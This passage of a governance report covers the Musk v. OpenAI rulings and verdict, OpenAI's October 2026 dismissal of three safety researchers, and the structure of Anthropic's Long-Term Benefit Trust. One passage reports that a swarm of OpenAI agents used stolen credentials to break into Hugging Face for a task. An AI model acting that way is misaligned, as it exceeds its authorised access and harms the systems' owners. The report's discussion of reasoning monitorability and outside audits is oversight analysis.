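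A donor can therefore sue to enforce the terms of a gift, but a former director cannot sue over the conflicts of interest of those who stayed. A sitting director of the Foundation, such as Christiano, presumably could if the attorney general were joined in the case. Members of the public cannot bring either kind of suit, although OpenAI's stated purpose is to benefit all of them.

### The former employees' brief

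In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their request with a proposed brief (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). The former employees argued that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025).

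The main contribution of the brief by twelve former OpenAI employees was to describe what nonprofit control had meant to the staff. According to Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure*, they said it was more than a formality and was a key reason they and many others had joined. They also considered it essential for attracting people who cared about safety, according to The Decoder. If they were right, a structure that rarely stops a release can still affect safety by changing who applies for jobs. They were probably not typical, though, given the staff's revolt against the nonprofit's board in November 2023.

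Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief on 1 May 2025. In a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), she wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. This was a reasonable view on a motion to dismiss, when a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations would support a claim if they were true. Later recruits' beliefs about OpenAI are also weak evidence of what its founders had promised Musk in 2015.

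Four days later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. There is no evidence that the brief influenced the decision. The twelve had relied on the nonprofit's control when they chose where to work, but they were not donors, and that reliance gave them no claim of their own.

### To trial

In the same order of 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims brought on the charity's behalf. She also dismissed the express contract claim, because emails spread over four years did not amount to an express contract. She let the charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment claims continue, and left the antitrust claims for a possible second phase.

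OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves nothing important for a jury to decide. The judge refused in January 2026. By then Musk's lawyers had obtained private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, around the time he and Altman were assuring Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. Brockman wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

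Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive. They could also show a man reluctant to make a promise he might break. The notes were probably Musk's best evidence for his fraud claims, but he dropped those claims in April 2026, days before the trial, saying he wanted to streamline the case. His remaining claims were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach of trust.

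According to Fortune (2026), Musk wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, a court order making OpenAI a nonprofit research organisation again, and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

### The verdict

The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Much of the argument was about Altman's honesty. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer told the jury the defendants "cannot win" if jurors did not believe Altman. But even if they did not believe him, OpenAI could win if they decided that Musk had sued too late.

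Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, from when he discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. The resulting cut-off dates come from The American Bazaar, and the other entries in this table come from the January 2026 order.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is being "swindled", by his own later testimony |
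| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for a for-profit partnership |
| March 2019 | Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in the for-profit arm |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft", and makes his last payment |
| 5 August 2021 | Cut-off for the charitable trust claim |
| 5 August 2022 | Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim |
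| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually. He testified to three phases of growing suspicion, the last beginning around 2022, but The Ringer (2026) judged that this made little impression on the jury. He had a point about what he knew in 2019. Altman told him then that investors "should never expect a profit", but there is no evidence that Altman told him how high the profit caps were, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the business.

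On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims had been filed too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. The claim against Microsoft failed too. Gonzalez Rogers was holding a hearing on possible remedies when the verdict arrived, according to Michigan Public (2026), and she ordered none.

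Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge warned that the appeal might be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, the Miami Herald reports. By 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on antitrust (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). No major news organisation appears to have reported a ruling on appeal by early December 2026, so the dismissal presumably still stands.

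### What the case decided

The jury decided when Musk knew enough to sue, not whether his donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* points out that the jury never reached the unclean hands defence either, so the verdict is not a finding about Musk's motives. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless said after the trial that the verdict confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (Daily Journal).

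Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on standing may stay relevant longer than the verdict. Other judges do not have to follow them, but a donor who sues in time can cite them. The verdict does not stop an attorney general from suing, because it concerned only what Musk knew and when.

Neither side had to prove whether OpenAI's structure protects safety. If Musk had won, OpenAI might have become a nonprofit again with the same safety tests and fewer resources. His loss does not vindicate the October 2025 restructuring, whose terms Bonta and Jennings had settled separately. This weakened one of Musk's earlier arguments. According to an April 2026 court filing by OpenAI, he had asked for the injunction partly on the ground that the attorneys general had not approved the change and might never do so.

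### Private suits as a safeguard

The case suggests that private suits are a poor way to protect a charity's purpose. They require a donor who gave for a specific purpose, kept evidence of it and can pay for years of litigation. Even Musk, the world's richest man, had no verdict until almost seven months after the restructuring closed. He also chose which claims to bring and which remedies to seek, and a competitor has reasons to seek the removal of OpenAI's leaders but little reason to seek a better safety committee.

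Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a structure erodes slowly. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled the business and that investors' profits were capped. By the time the change was unmistakable, he had, in the jury's view, known about it for too long to sue. An attorney general with regular access to the company is better placed to object at each step.

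The best argument for the suit is that it forced disclosure. Much of the public record of November 2023 depends on Sutskever's deposition and the testimony of Murati and McCauley, all of which came from this case.

The January 2026 order also corrects earlier accounts of the profit caps. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion in profits on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and initially $60 billion on its 2023 investment. These initial caps total $92 billion, far below the $1.3 trillion estimated in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. But the $60 billion cap was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025 and would have passed $370 billion after ten increases.

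According to another document, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", presumably a reference to the tax rules against using a charity to enrich private people. This was 21 months before the board dismissed him, so investors' alarm at the dismissal cannot be the only reason OpenAI later tried to end nonprofit control. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered as early as 2018 whether the big donors knew that OpenAI might "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

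Outsiders would probably never have seen these documents without the suit, and the attorneys general can now use them too. But Brockman's notes became public more than eight years after he wrote them, when the business had already restructured. The lawyers were also looking for evidence about promises to a donor, so they had little reason to ask whether the Safety and Security Committee had ever delayed a model.

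## OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three researchers said OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. The dismissals were the first public test of how the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the Foundation's board would handle a dispute between safety staff and management under the structure agreed eleven months earlier.

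### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task.

OpenAI brought in METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examined internal records to work out how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. They had six days, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), and critics thought OpenAI had given them too little time and access. The investigators called their own work "brief" in the report they published in late August.

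METR had already worked under restrictions at OpenAI. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post (METR, 2026). An outside evaluator under such restrictions depends heavily on the employee who handles its questions. In the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

Balesni, a founding member of the AI evaluator Apollo Research, also worked on the investigation. He and Korbak both studied whether developers can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Monitoring them this way was becoming harder, and Korbak had looked for the cause in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was also trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that nobody could monitor this way.

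Wang was a programme manager who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a petition for pacing in July.

### From the first report to the memo

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers said nothing publicly for a week.

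On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

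OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. It also gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it shared this memo with staff on Wednesday 7 October, the day before the researchers went public. If that date is right, the memo's author had probably read the letter, or at least its recommendations, before it was published.

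### The reasons each side gives

The three researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak of intellectual property | He never shared company intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
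| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI did not distinguish between the three researchers in its public explanation. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's denial that the decisions were "about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

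No one seriously disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time and cited its information rules, or that Korbak dealt with METR as part of his work, Balesni shared edited material with outsiders, and Wang opened a sensitive email not meant for her. The dispute is over whether any of these actions broke a rule, whether the three did other things they have not described, and why management dismissed them.

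OpenAI's denial does not fully contradict Korbak, who said the company objected to how he had talked to an auditor, not that it dismissed him for raising a concern. When OpenAI told NPR that the violations went "beyond" work with an evaluator, it seemed to imply that this work was part of the problem, although Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI could be telling the truth about its motives and still have dismissed someone over his dealings with the organisation investigating it.

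The dispute depends largely on what the rules were at the time. OpenAI called its policies "clear", but Korbak and colleagues replied that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time." A dated copy of the policy and a list of the material shared would probably settle most of the disagreement, but OpenAI released neither in October.

OpenAI may well have had good grounds for the dismissals. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which any company would want to protect. By his own account, Balesni judged which details were sensitive, and a manager could honestly have disagreed. The three deny being the source of another leak, to The Information, about a supposed new architecture that would make models harder to monitor. They argue they had no reason to leak it because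 the article undermined their own work on limits for such architectures. That is plausible, though someone worried about such a design might want the public to know about it.

The way OpenAI handled the dismissals counts against it more than the allegations do. Korbak says nobody told him what he was accused of saying, to whom or when. The researchers also mention a rumour that they had shared a "board-level memo", which OpenAI never raised with them. If this was one of the grounds for dismissal, OpenAI gave them no chance to answer it. WilmerHale had criticised the old board for giving Altman no such chance in 2023.

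METR could clarify what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. It may have been bound by confidentiality. It also had a reason to stay out of the argument, because OpenAI was then negotiating contracts with outside assessors.

The public evidence establishes neither retaliation nor serious misconduct. The case for misconduct rests on OpenAI's description of an investigation whose findings no one outside the company can read.

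### What the directors did

As of early December 2026, neither the SSC nor the Foundation's board appears to have commented publicly on the dismissals, and there is no public record that either reviewed them, before or after. According to CBS News, OpenAI said it had carried out a "thorough investigation", which AFP describes as internal. OpenAI does not appear to have named an outside investigator, whereas after Altman's dismissal it published a summary of WilmerHale's findings.

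The researchers could reach directors, at least to some extent. According to the letter, Balesni had been doing his cross-company work "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" and believed that senior people supported it. After their dismissal, the three wrote directly to the SSC, a channel OpenAI itself had pointed to. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company mentioned its "integrity hotline" and the SSC when the Right to Warn letter appeared. The directors had therefore probably heard of the complaint, but there is no public sign of what they did about it.

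Balesni's account also makes some directors possible witnesses. If they discussed his work with him, they would know whether he told them he was sharing material outside the company and whether anyone objected. They could have told the investigators this without revealing a secret, and may have done so.

OpenAI has faced a similar accusation before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024, had written a memo warning that its security was too weak to stop foreign spies. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, he said he received "an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board". The main official reason for his dismissal was also a leak, of a document he had shared with outside researchers. This is his account, and the events came before the restructuring, but employees who remember them would reasonably want to know whether directors now protect people who contact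 them.

The lack of a public record matters because employees deciding whether to answer an auditor's question frankly can't tell whether the SSC examined the evidence and agreed with management, objected privately, or never asked. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold findings about an individual, but the committee could have announced that it had looked into the dismissals without revealing those findings.

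That week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of his inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Nolan also reports that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither inquiry was about the dismissals, although Bonta's could lead to them if his lawyers ask for OpenAI's communications with METR. Press coverage of the dismissals mentions no action by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings.

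Responding to the dismissals, Congressman Greg Casar wrote that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. It is unclear whether he sent it. The researchers may not legally be whistleblowers, since Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, doubted that any statute protects disclosures to a private safety group.

### METR's access afterwards

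On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals became public, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their departure as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR.

OpenAI continued working with METR after the dismissals. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR as one of four outside assessors, alongside Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers to get rid of METR.

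The terms fall short of Altman's promise, though. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities within agreed limits and will sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the monitors themselves. METR will have only one training run to examine in the first phase, whereas an employee could follow a suspicion from one project into another. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had offered. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but agrees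 that it has not kept the September pledge.

One of the new rules covers the kind of conversation that Korbak says led to his dismissal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo would work inside OpenAI for four months. They may talk to OpenAI employees, but they can't publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI's protocols for the whole programme cover employee discussions, so METR probably works under a similar rule.

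This protects OpenAI from an assessor who publishes one employee's mistake or grudge. But if an engineer tells METR about a fault that doesn't appear in the records METR can see, OpenAI can keep the details out of the published report. Still, written rules partly meet the researchers' request for clarity. Employees are safer with a restrictive rule they can read than with one they learn about when a security guard takes their badge, as Korbak says happened to him.

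METR's work at Anthropic is a useful comparison. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how much they depended on redacted material. Readers may therefore have to take an auditor's conclusions on trust even when the auditor has seen a great deal, which makes it more important that employees can answer the auditor's questions without fear.

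### Ordinary discipline or a safety decision

There are good reasons for a board to stay out of a case like this. Directors hire a chief executive partly so that they don't have to decide which of several thousand employees keep their jobs. If every safety researcher could appeal to the SSC, managers would struggle to enforce confidentiality among the people who know most about the models. Someone who had leaked secrets could present the leak as safety work. Leaks can also be dangerous, because details of how to build a frontier model might help a less careful developer.

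But this last argument also gives the directors a reason to be involved. The mission rule, which bars OpenAI Group's directors and the SSC from considering shareholders' returns, covers security as well as safety. Deciding what to do about the three was arguably a security decision if they gave away information that mattered for security, or a safety decision if they were doing legitimate work with auditors. Either way, the rule would apply if the directors took up the matter. But it restricts the reasons directors may consider, so it has no obvious effect when managers make the decision and call it a personnel matter.

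The case for review is strongest for Korbak. In American listed companies, a committee of directors oversees the outside accountants so that managers don't control the people checking their work. If managers dismissed the employee who dealt with those accountants, citing his communications with them, that committee would want to know why. METR had been investigating a serious failure under OpenAI's management, and Korbak says the company's head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him. Korbak's successor now has a reason to give METR slightly less than it asks for, which METR might never notice.

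It is hard to show that the dismissals have discouraged staff from speaking. Some OpenAI staff still told Axios about their safety fears in November, though anonymously. Korbak, by contrast, had been speaking to an auditor his employer had invited in, which is a much better way to get technical information to someone who can check it.

Wang's case, as she describes it, looks more like a personnel matter, since an accidentally opened email has little to do with oversight. It would still be a strange reason to dismiss anyone if there were nothing else. Balesni's case is somewhere between a personnel matter and an oversight matter, depending mostly on what those board members knew.

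The SSC could have asked management which rule Korbak broke, whether that rule was in writing at the time, and whether METR had lost access to anything it needed. It could then have told staff that it had asked, and whether they could still speak freely to METR. It could have done this without reinstating anyone or judging the leak allegations itself.

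## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

No published document gives the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to halt a model's release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. The trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors and advise them, so to stop a release, they would have to persuade the board or replace enough of its members.

### How the trust works

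Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the trust into an investment agreement in 2021, then reworked it with lawyers and academics and announced the result in September 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the founders reasoned that customers, employees and suppliers can bargain over the risks they accept from an AI developer, but the general public can't because it has no contract with the company. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), but its directors answered only to shareholders, so the founders made the trust a shareholder with votes but no financial stake.

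*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how the trust works. The three drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they are well informed but hardly neutral. The trust owns a special class of shares, Class T, which carries votes for directors and almost no economic value. At first these shares elected one of five directors, and the number would rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised more money.

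Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies on the website AI Lab Watch, obtained the exact terms from the state of Delaware. According to his *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), the trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November. The right to the third could have come as late as May 2027, but Anthropic had reached the $6 billion fundraising milestone early.

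Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as grandchildren who will inherit, and the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who misbehaves. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Its goal is to strike the same balance that a PBC's directors must strike, so the trustees have no mandate to put safety above everything else.

Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to enforce its terms. The trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. Stein-Perlman worried they could use this right to subvert the trust, until someone independent told him it was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. Still, the company and its investors are the people best placed to take the trustees to court. If the founders had set up a charitable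 trust, an attorney general could have enforced it, as with the OpenAI Foundation.

The trust has five seats for voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms so that they regularly reassess one another. They hold no equity, and Anthropic says they are paid only for their time and service.

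The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would clearly exceed the benefit. It must also notify the trust before certain major steps. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops, and transferring stock with at least half of the voting power, which required five days' notice under the 2024 certificate. In principle, five days is enough for the trustees to replace the directors they elected. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only notice, so the article may mean that the trustees could block a decision by replacing directors.

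### Whether shareholders can override the trustees

The drafters also included what they called a failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described the trust as an experiment, and the failsafe protects shareholders if the trustees behave badly. The required majority grows over time, on the theory that the company will have learned more and the stakes will be higher.

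In May 2024, before he had the certificate, Stein-Perlman objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders could not judge the failsafe without knowing how large the majority had to be or who held the votes. He argued that if investors could easily abolish the trust, its members would avoid displeasing them, so the investors would never need to use that power.

The certificate answered part of this. Since November 2025, shareholders who wanted to change the trust's rights in the certificate have needed one of two majorities:

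- 85% of all the votes, leaving out the trust's own shares; or
- 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A stock that early investors bought, and 75% of the other preferred shares that carry votes.

For the year before that, either 75% of all votes or a simple majority of each of the same three groups was enough. Stein-Perlman also found that three-quarters of the directors had to agree. On a seven-member board, that would take six votes, including at least three of the four directors elected by the trust, and the trustees could replace any of those four who wavered.

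Brian Israel, a lawyer for Anthropic, said in 2024 that neither Amazon nor Google, which have invested billions of dollars in the company, held voting shares. Critics had feared that the two could vote the trust away. Their lack of votes gives the founders more weight. The founders can block the three-group route by themselves, and anyone with more than 15% of the votes can block the other. Outside investors therefore probably couldn't abolish the trust against the founders' wishes, but early investors might be able to with the agreement of the founders, who are among the managers the trustees are supposed to check.

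The certificate may not allow an override at all. In the September 2026 version, loops found no way to convert the Class T stock without the trust's consent. Stein-Perlman noticed a similar passage in 2024 but thought he must have misunderstood it. If loops is right, the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public, and the 85% figure may not describe that failsafe.

Stein-Perlman also posted *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter called "powerless" a huge overstatement. The commenter would use the word only if investors could trivially stop the trust from doing its job, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Stein-Perlman replied that the public evidence was consistent with investors holding "an axe over the Trust". Others pointed out that OpenAI's directors had the legal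 power they needed in November 2023 and still could not keep Altman out.

The published thresholds support the commenter's position on the legal question. Stein-Perlman himself tentatively called them reasonable after looking further into who held the shares. The comparison with OpenAI raises a different problem. A trust that elects directors depends on those directors being able to control the company. If nearly all of Anthropic's staff threatened to leave, an 85% threshold would not help the trustees.

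Critics and defenders also disagreed about why Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret. Stein-Perlman could hardly imagine a reason except that the details were weak and would make the company look bad. A commenter suggested that the details might instead be strong and might alarm investors who had just watched OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, told Stein-Perlman in 2024 that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. But on 22 October 2026 Bilanz still referred to rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. Four days later Anthropic published its listing documents, which revealed more about the arrangement, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

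### Empty seats and a late majority

Public announcements and Stein-Perlman's posts give a fairly complete record of who served.

| Date | Change | Trustees in office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic names Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson as the first trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves for the US AI Safety Institute | 3 |
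| May 2024 | Anthropic announces the trust's first director, Jay Kreps | 3 |
| November 2024 | The trust becomes entitled to three of five board seats | 3 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins the board | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins the trust | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins the trust; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board | 3 |
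| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins the board; Anthropic announces a trust-appointed majority | 3 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves the board | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins the trust | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves the trust for a job at Anthropic | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins the trust | 4 |

The trust had all five members for about three months of its first three years. One seat was still empty when the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Because the trustees choose their own successors, they are mainly responsible for the vacancies. They may have wanted to choose carefully, but a trust of three loses a third of its members if one resigns, and it has fewer people to read what the company sends.

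The trustees were also slow to use their votes. Their first director was due in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic announced Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, the following May. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, left the board at the same time, so it still had four members instead of the planned five. The trust became entitled to a majority in November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce one until Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board 17 months later, on 14 April 2026. That was still within the four years the company had promised in 2023.

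It isn't certain which four of the seven directors made up this majority. Anthropic had credited the trust with appointing Kreps, Hastings (the co-founder of Netflix) and Narasimhan, but had not done so when it announced Liddell, a former White House official. Stein-Perlman thought the company was counting Daniela Amodei. He believed the trust had gained control of her seat in November 2024 and never replaced her. She is the chief executive's sister, so a majority that relied on her would have been a weak check on him.

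By elimination, loops concluded that the fourth was Liddell. This fits Anthropic's announcement better. If the company had counted Daniela Amodei among the trust's directors since 2024, the trust would already have had three of the five directors when Hastings joined in 2025, and Anthropic would have had little reason to announce a majority as new in 2026.

The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May. loops presumed that he left because of a conflict of interest. His departure created the three-to-three split in which Dario Amodei could break ties. Amodei could not use the extra vote where he had a conflict of interest, which would presumably cover his own dismissal, though a tied vote would not have dismissed him anyway. The trustees could have ended the split at any time by filling the seat. It was still empty in early October, which suggests that they saw no urgent need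 for a majority.

Earlier versions of the certificate required either the director elected by outside investors or 61% of the board to approve certain matters, so three directors on a board of five (60%) could not approve them without the investors' director. An unpublished agreement listed these matters. They may have been routine financial ones, but outsiders could not check whether they included decisions such as dismissing the chief executive. The version that loops read in 2026 no longer had this clause.

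### Who the trustees are

Two of the first five trustees, Christiano and Matheny, had a background in AI risk. Christiano is an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Both left within eight months, and their successors came from other fields. Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Cuéllar was a judge on California's supreme court, and Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. Shah, who has been chair throughout, works in global health.

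Kingston, who teaches business ethics, thought in 2026 that the trust represented foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control less so. He noted as an exception that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The directors elected by the trust look similar, in that none of the four, if Liddell is one of them, made a career in AI safety.

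The trust's defenders can fairly reply that trustees mostly choose directors, and that knowing people who have run large organisations helps with that job. Anthropic emphasised that Narasimhan had overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in one of the most regulated industries. OpenAI's directors in 2023 knew a good deal about AI risk but little about how to dismiss a chief executive. Directors can also hire experts, but a board without specialists may not notice when a reassuring report on a model leaves out an important test.

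The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, but they could lose their independence in other ways. Cuéllar served for about seven months before he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said he stepped down from the trust to take the job, and nothing suggests that he favoured the company while he was a trustee. But his move shows that a trustee can go on to a senior post at the company, which might make future trustees less willing to annoy its executives. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce this risk, but no public document mentions one.

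Trustees also work with the people they oversee. When Fontaine joined, he said that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the existing trustees had convinced him that the company took AI's challenges seriously, according to Anthropic. The company expected Bernanke to contribute to its economic research. The drafters wanted this closeness because trustees who know the company can give better advice, but it also makes public disagreement less likely.

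### What the trustees see

Most of the trustees' known work is reading reports and giving advice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out which safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. Under the version in force in 2024, a designated staff member reported quarterly to the board and the trust on the company's compliance, "explicitly noting any deficiencies". The company also had to promptly send both bodies the results of its main safety evaluations. Later, the trustees received reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before the company released it.

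This gives the trustees better information than most outsiders have had about a frontier model. It also partly addresses one concern in the Right to Warn letter, because deficiencies are supposed to be reported to people who have no stake in the company. But the reports come from Anthropic, and an employee whose finding was left out would still need another way to reach the trustees.

Defenders of the trust say it provides meaningful oversight even if the trustees rarely step in, because its purpose is to guard against a shift in the company's priorities. Anthropic similarly wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. But a lack of intervention could mean either that the trust has not been needed or that it does not work. The trustees do not publish their advice, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has changed Anthropic's decisions.

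### The February 2026 policy change

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to unilaterally stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. This was the change that most obviously needed the trustees' attention. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

Under the policy, the board has the final decision on changes but must consult the trust. The trustees do not appear to have said publicly what they advised or whether they agreed among themselves.

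The record of appointments makes the trust look weak at that moment. It had three members, and Cuéllar had joined only the month before. Christiano, its one alignment researcher, had left almost two years earlier. Trust-appointed directors did not yet have a majority on the board, since Anthropic announced that majority only in April. Outsiders chosen by the trust held at most three of six seats, even if Liddell, who joined on 13 February, was a trust appointee and took part in the decision. The trustees had been entitled to fill more seats for over a year.

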